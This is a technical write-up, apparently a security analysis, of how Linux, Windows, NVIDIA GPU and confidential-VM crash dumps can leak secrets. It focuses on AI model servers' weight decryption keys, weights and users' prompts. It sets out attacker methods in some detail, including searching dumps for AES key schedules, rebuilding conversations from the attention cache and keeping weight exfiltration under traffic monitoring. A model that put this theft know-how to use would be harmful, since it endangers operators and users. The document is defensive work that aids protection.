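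Since 2019 OpenSSH has also encrypted private keys in memory while they are idle, using a key that it derives from 16 kilobytes of random data. This hampers attackers who can read memory only in small pieces or with errors. It would not protect the keys in a complete dump, because the dump also contains the random data.

The kernel resets a process's dumpable flag when the process switches accounts, so a daemon that starts as root and moves to a less privileged account has to clear the flag after the switch. If it clears the flag before, it becomes dumpable again on systems that use `systemd-coredump`, where `suid_dumpable` is 2, though only root can read the dump.

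### Excluding chosen pages

A program can call `madvise` with the flag `MADV_DONTDUMP` to have the kernel leave a range of its memory out of core dumps. The flag's developer wanted it for QEMU, which runs virtual machines and holds all of a guest's memory in its own process. In a message, Kerrisk, then the maintainer of the Linux manual, quoted test figures in which the flag shrank a QEMU core dump from 383 MB to 13 MB. The developer also suggested the flag for programs that handle secrets.

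An application sets up OpenSSL's secure heap by calling `CRYPTO_secure_malloc_init` with a total size and a minimum block size. OpenSSL then reserves one region of memory, puts an inaccessible guard page at each end, locks the region so that the kernel doesn't write it to disk when memory runs short, and marks it `MADV_DONTDUMP` so that the kernel leaves it out of core dumps. It stores the secret numbers of RSA and elliptic-curve private keys there.

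OpenSSL creates its secure heap only if the application calls `CRYPTO_secure_malloc_init`. Otherwise, `OPENSSL_secure_malloc` takes memory from the ordinary heap, and the private keys go into the dump. The initialization call returns 1 on full success and 2 if OpenSSL created the heap but could not apply all the protections, so a program that checks only for a nonzero result won't detect the missing protections.

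Libsodium's `sodium_malloc` gives each secret its own pages, with guard pages around them, and marks them `MADV_DONTDUMP`. `sodium_mlock` locks memory that a program already has and tries to exclude it from dumps. It does this with `madvise`, which fails if the address isn't at the start of a page, and libsodium ignores that failure. Calling `sodium_mlock` on a key in an ordinary variable therefore usually locks the key but doesn't exclude it from dumps.

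Libsodium's documentation also recommends setting the core size limit to zero outside development, though a piped handler may ignore it.

The `MADV_DONTDUMP` mark works only if the software that writes the dump checks for it. Linux's own dump code does, but a crash library that copies a process's memory has to make the check itself. A part of QEMU that runs programs built for other processors writes its own core dumps, and it included marked pages until a patch added the check. The debugger gdb's `gcore` command leaves out marked regions unless the `dump-excluded-mappings` setting is on.

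### Memory that the kernel cannot easily read

Linux 5.14 added a stronger form of exclusion, the `memfd_secret` system call. It creates a file that exists only in memory, and the program sets the file's size and maps it into its address space. The kernel then removes the file's pages from its own page tables, which translate addresses into physical memory locations. Only processes that hold the file's descriptor (the number a program uses to refer to an open file) can map the pages.

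The code by Rapoport (2021) marks every `memfd_secret` mapping as excluded from dumps, so the programmer does not have to. It also guards against dump software that ignores the mark, because a debugger or crash handler normally reads another process's memory through the kernel, and the kernel does not allow this for `memfd_secret` pages.

The Linux man page *memfd_secret(2)* lists the call's practical limits. Before Linux 6.5 an administrator had to enable it, and some processor architectures don't support it. Its pages count towards the process's locked-memory limit, and the computer cannot hibernate while any program is using them. A program also cannot pass pointers to this memory to system calls, so it must receive a key from the network in ordinary memory and then copy it across.

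### The Windows calls

On Windows, a program can call `WerRegisterExcludedMemoryBlock` with an address and a size to leave that block of memory out of error reports. Microsoft introduced the function in 2017, mainly for programs that hold a lot of data of no use in debugging, such as game textures. `WerAddExcludedApplication` excludes a whole program, identified by the name of its executable file, for one user or, with administrator rights, for all users.

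Both calls belong to Windows Error Reporting and control only what that service collects. A program that uses Crashpad writes its minidumps with other code, so its developers would have to exclude the key from those minidumps too. Task Manager can also save a full dump of a running program without using Windows Error Reporting.

### A key that reaches the dump anyway

Excluding a page from a dump protects only the copy of the key on that page. Suppose a model server requests a 32-byte weight decryption key from a key server over an encrypted web connection. The model server's programmer has set aside one page for the key and marked it `MADV_DONTDUMP`. The key server replies with a short text document that contains the key in base64, which encodes the 32 bytes as 44 printable characters.

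| Step | Copy of the key | In the dump |
|---|---|---|
| The encryption library decrypts the reply | Base64 text in a network buffer | Yes |
| The web library builds a response object | Base64 text in a string | Yes |
| The server picks out the field with the key | Base64 text in another string | Yes |
| The server decodes the text into the excluded page | 32 raw bytes | No |
| The encryption library prepares to decrypt the weights | A 240-byte AES key schedule on the heap, starting with the key | Yes |
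| The processor decrypts the weights | Parts of the schedule in registers | If the crash happens during this step |

If the server then crashes because a weight file is damaged, the kernel goes through the process's mappings one at a time. It skips the excluded page but copies the whole heap, including freed blocks that still hold old data. Whoever has the dump can find the key by searching for an AES key schedule, or by running `strings` and looking for the field name.

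OpenSSL's secure heap would not prevent this. OpenSSL keeps the private numbers of signing keys there, but it allocates the working state of its AES ciphers, including the key schedule, on the ordinary heap. Libsodium lets a programmer protect the schedule, because one of its AES interfaces builds it in memory that the caller supplies, which can come from `sodium_malloc`. The copies in the web library would remain unless the programmer used a library that accepts buffers from memory excluded from dumps.

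The server could clear its dumpable flag before it requests the key and restore the flag once the weights have loaded. This would keep the key out of dumps from crashes during loading, but a later crash would still dump any copies of the key left in freed memory.

A more reliable method follows the design of `ssh-agent`. A small, undumpable process requests the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the model server through shared memory. The model server never holds the key, so its dump can't contain the key. The weights are still in the model server's memory, and keeping them out of a dump means excluding a region of many gigabytes.

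### New processes, new programs and administrators

A Linux program starts another program in two steps. It calls `fork` to make a copy of itself, and the copy calls `exec` to replace its memory with that of the new program. The protections differ in which of these steps they survive.

| Mechanism | After `fork` | After `exec` | How root can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core size limit | The copy inherits it | It stays in force | Raise the limit, or send dumps to a handler that ignores it |
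| Cleared dumpable flag | The copy inherits it | The kernel sets the flag back to 1 for ordinary programs | Attach a debugger and copy the memory |
| `MADV_DONTDUMP` | The same pages stay excluded | The mark disappears along with the old memory | Tell gdb to include marked regions |
| `memfd_secret` | Both processes can use the pages | The pages disappear, but the descriptor stays open unless the program asked for it to close | Take control of the process with a debugger |

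According to the manual, `exec` resets the dumpable flag. If a server clears its own flag and then passes a key to a helper program, for example in an environment variable, the helper still starts with the flag at 1, and its crash produces a normal dump containing the key. The helper has to clear the flag itself, as early as possible.

An administrator can protect a program without changing its code by removing its user's permission to read the executable file. According to the Linux man-pages, such a program produces no core dump, because the dump could reveal the file's contents. If `suid_dumpable` is set to 2, however, the kernel still sends the core dump handler a dump that only root may read.

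Linux bans attaching a debugger to an undumpable process but exempts processes with the privilege to trace others, which root normally has. The manual doesn't mention this exception. Keys in `memfd_secret` pages are harder for root to get, because a debugger can't read those pages directly and would have to make the process copy the key elsewhere. Administrators can prevent this by using a Linux security module called Yama to forbid all attaching until the next restart, but root could restart the machine with the restriction off.

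None of these settings removes a process's memory from a kernel crash dump. Whether the dump includes the key depends on how the administrator configured kdump.

### What engineers lose

Clearing the dumpable flag makes debugging harder than the other methods do. The kernel never starts the crash handler, so engineers get neither a dump nor the handler's log entry with a stack trace. If an administrator has enabled the kernel's audit log, they may still learn of the crash there, because the kernel reports it before checking the flag. The audit record includes the signal that ended the process but not the function that failed. Engineers working under the program's own account also cannot attach a debugger to the running process, so they need administrator rights to investigate a server that has hung.

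Setting the core dump size limit to zero interferes less with debugging. Engineers can still attach a debugger, and `systemd-coredump` still logs the crash, although it does not save the memory.

Excluding single pages from a dump removes very little debugging information, and excluding large regions can even help. QEMU's developers left the guest's memory out of their dumps but kept the 13 MB that described QEMU's own state, in a file small enough to move easily. As with Scrash, more useful information is lost when the fault is in the code that handles the secret.

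Companies can leave dumps on in test systems, where the keys protect nothing, but some faults appear only under real traffic. If a server keeps its key in a separate process, only that process has to go without dumps, and the rest of the server can still produce full ones. The separate process can be a few hundred lines of code with few faults.

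## Host and GPU core dumps from AI model servers

A dump of a model server, the program that runs an AI model and answers requests, can expose far more than a dump of `ssh-agent`. The server's secrets are spread across the computer's ordinary memory and the separate memory on the GPU card. GPU programmers call the ordinary memory host memory, even when no virtual machine is involved. Linux can write host memory to a core dump, and NVIDIA's driver can write GPU memory to a GPU core dump, so one fault can produce two files containing different secrets.

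### Where the key, the weights and the prompts are

vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, can load encrypted weights through Tensorizer, a library from the cloud company CoreWeave. In vLLM's example, the operator encrypts the weights with a randomly generated key and later gives the server the same key file to decrypt them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a format that also encrypts weights purely in software and works with vLLM, so a server needs no special hardware to use it.

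The server reads the key and the encrypted weights into host memory, decrypts the weights on the processor, and copies the decrypted weights to the GPU, which needs them for every request. The server turns each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the GPU calculates several lists of numbers for each token. It keeps these lists in the attention cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token of the reply.

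| Item | In host memory | In GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decryption key | From the start of loading, possibly until the server stops | No, if the processor does the decryption |
| Decrypted weights | During loading, and longer if the server keeps a copy | For as long as the server runs |
| Prompts and replies | As text and as tokens | As tokens, for requests in progress |
| Attention cache | Only if the server moves part of it there to save space | Yes |

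The attention cache can be larger than the weights. A model shaped like Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 328 kilobytes of cache for each token. Eight GPUs with 80 GB each have 640 GB of memory, and the model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. The remaining 500 GB would hold about 1.5 million tokens of users' conversations.

Anyone who has the model's weights can turn these numbers back into text. In the first layer of a typical current model, one of the lists cached for each token depends only on which token it is. A thief can calculate that list for every token in the model's vocabulary (perhaps 130,000) and find the one that matches each cached list. If the weights are public, the conversations are the main secret in a GPU dump.

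### Why encrypted weights end up in host dumps

Whether a Linux core dump includes model weights depends on how the server loaded them and on `coredump_filter`, the setting that selects which types of memory to dump. By default, vLLM maps unencrypted weight files into memory (vLLM's loading options), and the kernel's default filter leaves out file-backed memory. According to NVIDIA, the loader allocates GPU memory and copies the data there from the mapping. If the server crashes at this point, the core dump contains the heap and stacks but not the 140 GB of mapped weights.

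A server cannot use weights directly from a memory-mapped encrypted file, because the mapping contains only ciphertext. It has to write the decrypted weights elsewhere, normally into anonymous memory, which the default core dump filter includes. Encrypting the files therefore protects the weights on disk, but it moves the readable copy from memory that the kernel leaves out of a core dump to memory that the kernel includes. If the files are unencrypted, leaving the weights out of the dump protects very little, since they are already on the server's disk.

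How much of the model gets into the dump depends on the loader and when the crash happens. If the loader decrypts all 140 GB of a model shaped like Llama 3 70B before copying any of it to the GPU, a crash just before the copy produces a dump containing the whole model. A loader that handles one block of weights at a time exposes much less, because the largest block is about 2.1 GB.

Once the weights are on the GPU, the loader frees its buffers. The standard C library on Linux returns very large blocks to the kernel immediately, so a host core dump from a later crash usually won't contain the weights. Small blocks, such as those holding the 32-byte key and its AES key schedule, stay in the process's memory, often with their old contents. The key can therefore remain in host memory long after the weights are gone.

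Some ways of loading unencrypted weights also put them in anonymous memory. For files on a network, vLLM recommends its "eager" option, which reads each file fully into the processor's memory. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* describes a deployment with 554 GiB of weights in which a loader that reads large blocks in parallel, together with a better file layout, cut loading time from about 76 minutes to 5. Such a loader reads into its own buffers, which the kernel would include in a dump, but a crash is much less likely during 5 minutes of loading than during 76.

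If a separate process holds the key and passes the decrypted weights to the model server through shared memory, the weights may still end up in the server's core dump. By default, the Linux kernel leaves shared memory out of a dump only while that memory has a name in the file system. Programmers often delete the name once both processes have opened the memory, so that nothing is left behind after a crash, but deleting it causes the kernel to include the weights in the dump.

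An operator can keep weights in shared anonymous memory out of a core dump by setting `coredump_filter` to hexadecimal 31 instead of 33. The dump will still include the heap and stacks. The filter can't exclude weights in private anonymous memory without also excluding the heap and stacks, which engineers need, so the programmer has to mark the buffers holding those weights `MADV_DONTDUMP` individually.

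A host core dump doesn't include GPU memory, even if the driver has mapped part of it into the server process's address space. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel never dumps device memory such as a graphics card's frame buffer, whatever the value of `coredump_filter`.

### What else a thief finds next to the key

Some key formats make the key easy to find in a dump. CryptoTensors' documentation shows keys as short text records, with one field for the algorithm's name, `aes256gcm`, and another for the key in base64. A program can register a key file once, and the library retrieves the right key whenever it loads a model. If the record is still in memory when the server crashes, a thief can run `strings` on the dump and search for the algorithm's name instead of looking for a key schedule.

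The decryption key is useful only to someone who can get the encrypted weights, which the dump may also help an attacker do. vLLM's Tensorizer loader can take an Amazon S3 access key from its settings or from environment variables and use it to fetch the weights. A host dump from such a server could therefore contain both the S3 access key and the decryption key, much as Cariad's heap dump contained the keys to its storage. Operators can prevent an attacker from using the dump to download the weights by restricting the S3 access key to their own network or by having a separate program download the file.

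The key can leak from more places on a server with several GPUs. vLLM usually runs one worker process per GPU, and its Tensorizer example saves each worker's share of the weights as a separate file. If eight workers each decrypt their own file, each needs a copy of the key, and a crash in any of them could put the key in a dump.

### How NVIDIA's driver dumps a GPU

A fault on the GPU doesn't normally end the server process. The driver marks the process's connection to the GPU as unusable, and the server gets an error the next time it tries to use the GPU. GPU core dumps are off by default, according to NVIDIA's manual for its GPU debugger, CUDA-GDB. An operator turns them on by setting the environment variable `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION` to 1 before the server starts.

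When GPU core dumps are turned on and a GPU thread makes an illegal memory access, the driver writes a file containing the state of the GPU's threads and every region of GPU memory it can reach. It then calls `abort()`, which ends the host process with a signal that normally produces a core dump. Turning on GPU dumps therefore also turns on host dumps for faults that would otherwise have ended in an ordinary error message. The machine's `core_pattern` determines where the host dump goes, which on many systems is `systemd-coredump`, and the GPU settings determine where the GPU dump goes.

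A GPU dump by itself is a large block of numbers with memory addresses but no names. The host process records the name, dimensions and GPU address of each block of weights, so a thief who has both dumps can use the host dump as an index to the GPU dump. CUDA-GDB can open both files at once without a GPU. Engineers can therefore inspect them on an ordinary workstation, which gives people another reason to copy the files off the server.

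Linux's core dump settings don't affect the GPU dump because, as with Cariad's heap dump, the kernel doesn't write it. An operator who has disabled core dumps on a machine may still get GPU dumps.

The variable `CUDA_COREDUMP_FILE` sets where the GPU dump goes. Its value can be a file name with placeholders for the machine's name, the process ID and the time. If it names an existing named pipe, a file through which one program passes data to another, the driver streams the dump into the pipe. If the value begins with a vertical bar, the driver passes the dump to the shell command that follows. NVIDIA's example compresses the dump with `gzip`, but the command could also encrypt the dump or send it to another machine.

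The Linux setting `core_pattern` controls where host core dumps go, and only an administrator can change it. But anyone who can edit a model server's environment variables, for example in its container's configuration file, can redirect its GPU dumps. Companies should therefore review changes to these variables as carefully as changes to the server's code.

An operator can also dump the GPU of a server that hasn't failed. If `CUDA_ENABLE_USER_TRIGGERED_COREDUMP` is set to 1, the driver opens a named pipe for each process that uses the GPU, and writing to the pipe triggers a dump. The feature is meant for servers that have stopped responding, but on a working server with default dump settings, it gives anyone who can write to the pipes a way to copy the weights without causing a fault.

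The server's programmers can control GPU dumps from inside the program, but NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* warns that environment variables set before the GPU software initialises permanently override these settings. A program that switches dumps off through this interface will still write them if its environment has switched them on. To make sure dumps stay off, the program would have to remove the variables from its environment before it first uses the GPU.

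Several processes can share one GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. According to the debugger manual, if one of them triggers a core dump, all the others fault too, and each one that has core dumps enabled writes its own. A bug in one team's program can therefore cause another team's process to write its weights to disk.

### What each flag leaves out

A second variable, `CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS`, takes a list of flags that make the dump smaller.

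| Flag | What the driver leaves out | What a model server keeps there |
|---|---|---|
| `skip_global_memory` | The GPU's large main memory | Weights, attention cache, tokens |
| `skip_shared_memory` | A small, fast store that groups of threads use together | Pieces of weights and intermediate results in use |
| `skip_local_memory` | Memory private to each thread | Values that don't fit in registers |
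| `skip_constbank_memory` | Constant memory | Mainly sizes and addresses passed to a GPU function |
| `skip_nonrelocated_elf_images` | Copies of GPU program files from before the driver adjusted their addresses | Program code |
| `log_only` | The entire file, though the driver still logs the error | Nothing is written |

Only the first flag matters much for the weights. NVIDIA's debugger manual says that it leaves out global and constant memory. The programming interface instead describes it as leaving out global data "that does not belong to any context", which could mean that it keeps the memory a program has allocated for itself. The manual appears to be correct, because in a log that vLLM's developers published from a run with the flag, the driver wrote 0 bytes of global memory although the program had data on the GPU.

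No flag excludes the GPU threads' registers from a core dump, so the only way to keep them out is to write no dump. The registers can contain weights, but not many. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has about 35 MB of registers, equal to 0.2 per cent of a 17.5 GB share of the weights.

`log_only` is the safest choice for weights and prompts. The driver records the error type, the address of the failed instruction and the stack trace, and writes no file. This is enough to identify the function that failed, but not to examine the values it was using.

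Operators can easily lose these exclusions by accident. Older versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming software, had a single variable, `CUDA_ENABLE_LIGHTWEIGHT_COREDUMP`, that left memory out of the dump. NVIDIA removed it in CUDA 13.0, released in 2025, so servers whose start scripts still rely on it will presumably produce full dumps after an upgrade. Exclusions can also be lost through the programming interface, because each call that sets the flags overwrites the earlier settings. If a program excludes global memory and a library later sets only the compression flag, the next dump will be compressed but will contain the weights.

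The default file name for a GPU core dump is `core_TIME_HOSTNAME_PID.nvcudmp` in the debugger manual, but `core.cuda.HOSTNAME.PID` in the programming interface. A clean-up job that looks for only one of these patterns may leave old dumps in place.

### What vLLM's developers recommend

In August 2025 the vLLM project published Kaichao You's *CUDA Core Dump*, a guide to debugging illegal memory accesses. It recommends turning on GPU dumps with all five `skip` flags in the table, because a large model fills almost all of the GPU's memory and a full dump would be "impractical (hundreds of GiB of data)". NVIDIA's documentation for CUDA 13.3 groups the same five flags under the name "lightweight".

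The guide also suggests storing dumps in a persistent directory, because a container's files disappear with the container when a task fails. It advises against GPU dumps in production because they require extra checks that slow the GPU even when nothing goes wrong, and it recommends turning the feature on only once operators can reproduce a fault. It doesn't discuss keeping the dumps' contents secret.

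An operator who follows this advice still gets most of the protection, because the flags that save space also leave out the weights and the attention cache. But the guide gives no reason to keep `skip_global_memory` when disk space is plentiful or a bug depends on the data. A full dump is more dangerous in the persistent directory, because it outlives the container and anyone with access to the directory can read it. The guide's commands write to `/tmp`, which all accounts on a machine normally share, so only file permissions stop other accounts from reading the dump.

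The recommended settings don't affect the host dump, which contains the weight decryption key. In the guide's first example, the driver writes its GPU file and the shell then prints "core dumped", meaning the kernel has also dumped the host process. Kaichao You found that this second dump contains little useful information and is hard to analyse. That may be true for debugging a GPU fault, but the host dump would be much more useful than the GPU dump to an attacker looking for the key.

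NVIDIA's `skip_abort` flag prevents the host dump by letting the process continue. The guide advises against it because tests showed that the program can then miss the error and carry on with corrupted data. A server can avoid both problems by clearing the process's dumpable flag in advance and letting the driver abort the process as usual, so that the kernel writes no host dump.

Kaichao You's follow-up post, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, covers GPU functions that never finish. The operator writes a megabyte of zeros to the driver's pipe, then opens the dump to find the line of code where the GPU is stuck. The commands again include all five `skip` flags, and the engineers found the line without any GPU memory in the file. For this kind of fault, a full dump would have added risk without much benefit.

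The August guide also mentions having the GPU stop at a fault and wait for an engineer to attach a debugger. This creates no file, but whoever attaches can read all of GPU memory. NVIDIA's manual says that on some Linux systems the debugger can attach only if it runs as root or the operator sets Yama's `ptrace_scope` to zero. Setting it to zero loosens the debugging rules for every process on the machine, and the manual shows how to make the change permanent. If someone does this to fix a GPU bug and forgets to reverse it, other programs under the same account can more easily read the server's key from live memory.

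The faults that lead engineers to turn on GPU dumps often appear with new models. The August guide describes a GPU function that assumed two of a model's dimensions were equal. They differed in a new model, GLM-4.5V, so the function read memory it shouldn't have. GLM-4.5V's weights are public, but an AI company testing an unreleased model could hit the same kind of bug. Its engineers would then turn on memory dumps on a machine that holds the company's most valuable weights.

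Many other failures don't produce a GPU dump. Running out of GPU memory doesn't, because the driver reports it as an ordinary error, and neither do hardware faults on the links between GPUs.

### A 140 GB leak and a 32-byte leak

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. If a server splits it evenly over eight GPUs, each GPU holds 17.5 GB of weights, and a full dump of one GPU contains an eighth of the model. Servers often split every layer across all the GPUs, in which case the dump contains a slice of each layer. That slice can't run as a model or be used to calculate the missing slices, so a thief needs dumps from all eight GPUs.

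The eight dumps can come from different crashes, and even different servers, as long as every server splits the model in the same way. If faults struck the eight positions at random, one at a time, a thief would need about 22 dumps on average to collect all eight. According to the August guide, when a worker process exits, GPUs that were using its memory can also hit illegal accesses, so with dumps turned on for every worker, a single crash might write several of the eight files, or even all of them.

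A dump from one GPU can contain all the weights of a smaller model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and fits on one GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model also fits if the company has compressed it to half a byte per parameter, or 35 GB in total.

The host dump gives access to the same weights with far less data to send. If the server has unloaded its buffers, the dump might be a few gigabytes, and it contains a 32-byte key that decrypts the entire weights file. The table shows how long each item would take to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

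| What leaves the network | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full dumps of eight 80 GB GPUs | 640 GB | 85 minutes |
| The weights from those dumps | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| One GPU's share of the weights | 17.5 GB | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| A host core dump of 4 GB | 4 GB | 32 seconds |
| The weight decryption key | 32 bytes | Less than a millisecond |

A company can notice 140 GB of weights leaving a network that normally sends out only text. It can also cap outgoing traffic. With a cap of 10 GB a day, copying the weights would take at least two weeks. Compression would hardly shorten this, because much of the data in weights looks random.

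Traffic monitoring cannot be relied on to detect theft of the key. A thief who can read the host dump on the server can search it there and send out only a single line of text, or write the key down on paper. Copying out the whole dump may not raise suspicion either, because a 4 GB crash file attached to a support ticket is not unusual.

This comparison favours the thief only if the encrypted file is already within reach. Otherwise the thief must also copy the 140 GB of ciphertext, and the total traffic is the same as for a theft of the weights. Encrypted weights are often easier to reach, though, because the encryption is meant to let a company keep them in ordinary cloud storage, send them to a customer's data centre or copy them to many servers. Large transfers of the encrypted file are then routine, and a monitoring system would have to distinguish the thief's copy from the legitimate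 ones.

Replacing a leaked key also works less well for encrypted weights than for signing. Tokens signed with a revoked key stop working, but after a company re-encrypts its weight files, the old key still decrypts any old copy a thief has saved. The company can reduce this risk by encrypting each GPU's share of the weights under a separate key. On an eight-GPU server, a dump from one worker then exposes the key to only an eighth of the model, provided the workers never hold each other's keys.

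NVIDIA's descriptions of GPU core dumps and vLLM's two posts report no case of weights or a weight decryption key leaking through a dump. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because they are debugging guides, not studies of security incidents. The host route depends on the same weaknesses as the leaks from Linux crash handlers and Cariad's server, and the only part specific to AI is a key worth stealing. The GPU route requires someone to turn on a feature that is off by default, leave out the flags vLLM recommends, and then lose control of up to eight very large files. The key in the host dump is therefore the more urgent problem for a company that relies on encrypted weights.

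## Guest crashes in confidential VMs on AMD and Intel processors

The administrator of an ordinary model server can read its memory at any time, so turning off dumps protects the weight decryption key only from people with fewer rights. A confidential VM also shuts out the administrator of the host, the machine that runs the VM, because the processor shields the guest's memory. AMD's current design is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). With either, dumping a crashed guest from the host yields almost nothing usable. But the guest can still write a dump of its own memory, and the disk and network it writes to normally belong to the host.

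### What a host gets when it dumps a guest

A host can copy an ordinary VM's memory to a file without help from the guest. The management tool libvirt can do this automatically when a guest crashes, and the file is as revealing as any other kernel crash dump.

AMD's processors encrypt each confidential VM's memory under a separate key. Software that reads the memory with any other key gets unintelligible data, according to QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*. Searching a dump of that data for an AES key schedule fails because the schedule is encrypted too.

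QEMU itself can read even less of an SNP or TDX guest's memory, because Linux keeps the guest's private pages in memory that QEMU cannot map. A crash dump of the whole host copies physical memory, so it would include an SNP guest's ciphertext. Intel designed TDX to return zeros when the host reads a guest's private memory.

Ciphertext can leak information. AMD's encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so anyone who compares two copies can see which blocks have changed. In the CipherLeaks attack of 2021, researchers recovered signing keys by watching how the ciphertext of a guest's saved registers changed as the guest ran. A single crash dump is not enough for this method because it captures only one snapshot, and AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the host.

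AMD's original SEV protected memory but left the guest's registers open to the host. AES instructions hold parts of the key schedule in registers, so a host that stopped the guest at the right moment could collect some of a key. The second version, SEV-ES, encrypts the registers too, and SNP keeps that protection. Intel's TDX also hides them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that a TDX guest therefore handles many operations itself that the host would otherwise handle by reading the guest's registers, and passes on only the values the host needs.

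Both designs let the guest share some pages with the host, because virtual disks and network cards can't work unless the two exchange data. Most device traffic passes through a buffer that a Linux guest shares at boot. The buffer is usually 6 per cent of the guest's memory, with a limit of 1 GB. A host dump includes this buffer in readable form, with any old data left in it. That data is ciphertext if the guest encrypts its disk and network traffic, but if the disk is unencrypted, it may include pieces of files the guest read some time ago.

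### What a guest tells the host when it fails

A TDX guest that can't continue can call `ReportFatalError`. Linux uses it very early in boot, for example when a required security attribute is missing. According to Shutemov in *x86/tdx*, an ordinary panic at that stage would hang the machine without any message. The call carries its message in eight registers of eight bytes each, so the message can be at most 64 bytes long.

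KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, hands the call to the program managing the guest. Shahar (2025), in *KVM*, describes a test of this. QEMU then records a guest panic with an error code, the guest's text and, if the guest supplied one, the address of a page with more text. The QEMU patch *i386/tdx* added the page address in May 2025. Host software shouldn't trust the text, since the guest can put anything there.

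The guest's owner has the opposite concern, that the message could leak secrets to the host. Intel's message has room for two 32-byte keys, so keeping secrets out of it depends on the guest kernel sending only prepared error strings. On AMD, an SEV-ES or SNP guest can ask the host to end it and give a reason, but the reason is a 12-bit code.

The console leaks more than either call. When Linux panics, it prints a stack trace and the failing processor's general registers to the console, which in a VM is often a virtual serial port that the host records. This output can include eight-byte pieces of whatever data the kernel was handling. A whole key is unlikely to appear, because Linux doesn't print the registers that the AES instructions use. The owner can prevent the leak by building the guest image without a serial console.

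### How the guest's own dump reaches the host

In Red Hat's (2025) proof of concept for TDX, a tool called Trustee attests the VM at boot and only then decrypts its disk. A model server can get the key to decrypt its weights in the same way.

From then on, the key is in guest memory, and a core dump of the model server can contain it. If `systemd-coredump` saves that dump on an unencrypted virtual disk, the host can read it from the disk image.

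A panic of the guest's kernel takes a different route, through kdump:

1. At boot, the guest kernel reserves memory for a crash kernel, in the amount given by the `crashkernel=` option on its command line. A service later loads a second kernel and a small set of dump tools into this space.
2. When the first kernel panics, the virtual processor that hit the fault stops the others and saves their registers.
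3. An SNP guest also has the host shut down those other virtual processors, because the hardware blocks access to the pages that hold the registers of an active virtual processor.
4. The guest converts its shared pages back to private ones, so that the crash kernel can read all memory in the same way.
5. The first kernel jumps to the crash kernel. The VM does not restart, so it keeps its memory key, and the crash kernel can read the first kernel's memory unencrypted.
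6. A program called `makedumpfile` filters and compresses this memory and writes it to a disk or sends it over the network. The VM then restarts.

AMD engineer Ashish Kalra proposed the Linux code for SNP guests in April 2024, in the patch series *x86/snp*, but it didn't work reliably at first. The guest hung when the dump program touched the register page of the processor it was running on. Kalra (2025), in *x86/sev*, fixed this by marking that page as offline, so that `makedumpfile` skips it. Kalra separately corrected a comparison that had left one page shared by mistake, which caused a fault when the dump program reached it.

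Maintainers accepted both fixes in May 2025. Ingo Molnar, one of the maintainers, remarked that kdump had probably never really worked on SNP. Before the fixes, a company that had carelessly configured kdump in its SNP guests may have been safe because the dumps failed. A kernel update can remove that protection, so it makes sense to check where the dumps go before updating.

### What `makedumpfile` leaves out

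The `makedumpfile` program takes a dump level, which is the sum of the numbers for the kinds of page it should omit.

| Number | Pages left out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pages filled with zeros |
| 2 | File data cached in memory, without private kernel data attached |
| 4 | File data cached in memory, with private kernel data attached |
| 8 | Memory belonging to ordinary processes |
| 16 | Free pages |

Red Hat and Ubuntu systems normally use dump level 31, which omits all five page types. The dump then leaves out the model server's heap, which holds the weight decryption key. The key is therefore more likely to leak through a core dump of the server process, and servers also crash more often than kernels.

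A level 31 dump still contains the kernel's data, including the key that unlocks an encrypted disk. Suppose a guest encrypts its main disk but sends kernel dumps to a small unencrypted partition, a common arrangement because the crash kernel can't easily open the main disk. The host needs both the kernel dump and the model server's old core dumps to get the weight key. It takes the disk key from the kernel dump, decrypts the main disk, and finds the core dumps there.

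### When the output stays protected

| Destination of the dump | What the host can read |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted virtual disk | Everything in the dump |
| Virtual disk encrypted with a key that only the guest has | Ciphertext and the approximate size of the dump |
| Network file share without encryption | Everything in the dump, from the network traffic |
| SSH connection to a server the owner controls | Ciphertext, provided the guest checks the server's identity |
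| Temporary disk encrypted with a random key made at boot | Ciphertext that nobody can read after a restart |

A core dump from an ordinary process is easy to protect, because the running guest has already unlocked its disk and the file system encrypts whatever the crash handler writes. A kdump is harder to protect, because the crash kernel starts without access to the encrypted disk and has to obtain the key again. In 2025 Linux developers added an option for the first kernel to leave the disk key in the memory reserved for the crash kernel, so that the crash kernel doesn't have to contact the key server.

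Sending the dump over SSH requires a login key in the crash kernel's files, which may be on a disk the host can read. Restricting this login to adding files prevents a host that copies the key from fetching earlier dumps. Encrypting the dump to a public key avoids storing any secret in the guest. IBM's mainframes let the host take a dump that only the guest's owner can open.

### The debug setting

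AMD and Intel also provide a way for the host to read a guest's memory so developers can debug the guest from outside. On AMD, the host sends the processor's firmware a command with the address and length of some encrypted memory and a place to put the result, and the firmware decrypts it. The command fails if the guest's policy doesn't allow debugging, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*. QEMU does not support the command, but a host administrator could write a program that uses it. Intel's version lets the host read the memory and registers of a guest whose debug attribute is on.

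The host supplies the policy or attributes when it creates the VM, and they stay fixed for the VM's lifetime. The settings have opposite meanings on AMD's older and newer designs.

| Guest | Setting | Debugging allowed if | Where a key server finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV and SEV-ES | Bit 0 of the policy | The bit is 0 | Included in the calculation of the launch measurement |
| SEV-SNP | Bit 19 of the policy | The bit is 1 | The policy field of the signed report |
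| TDX | Bit 0 of the attributes | The bit is 1 | The attributes field of the signed report |

QEMU's default SNP policy is 0x30000, which sets bits 16 and 17 and leaves debugging off. With debugging on, it would be 0xB0000.

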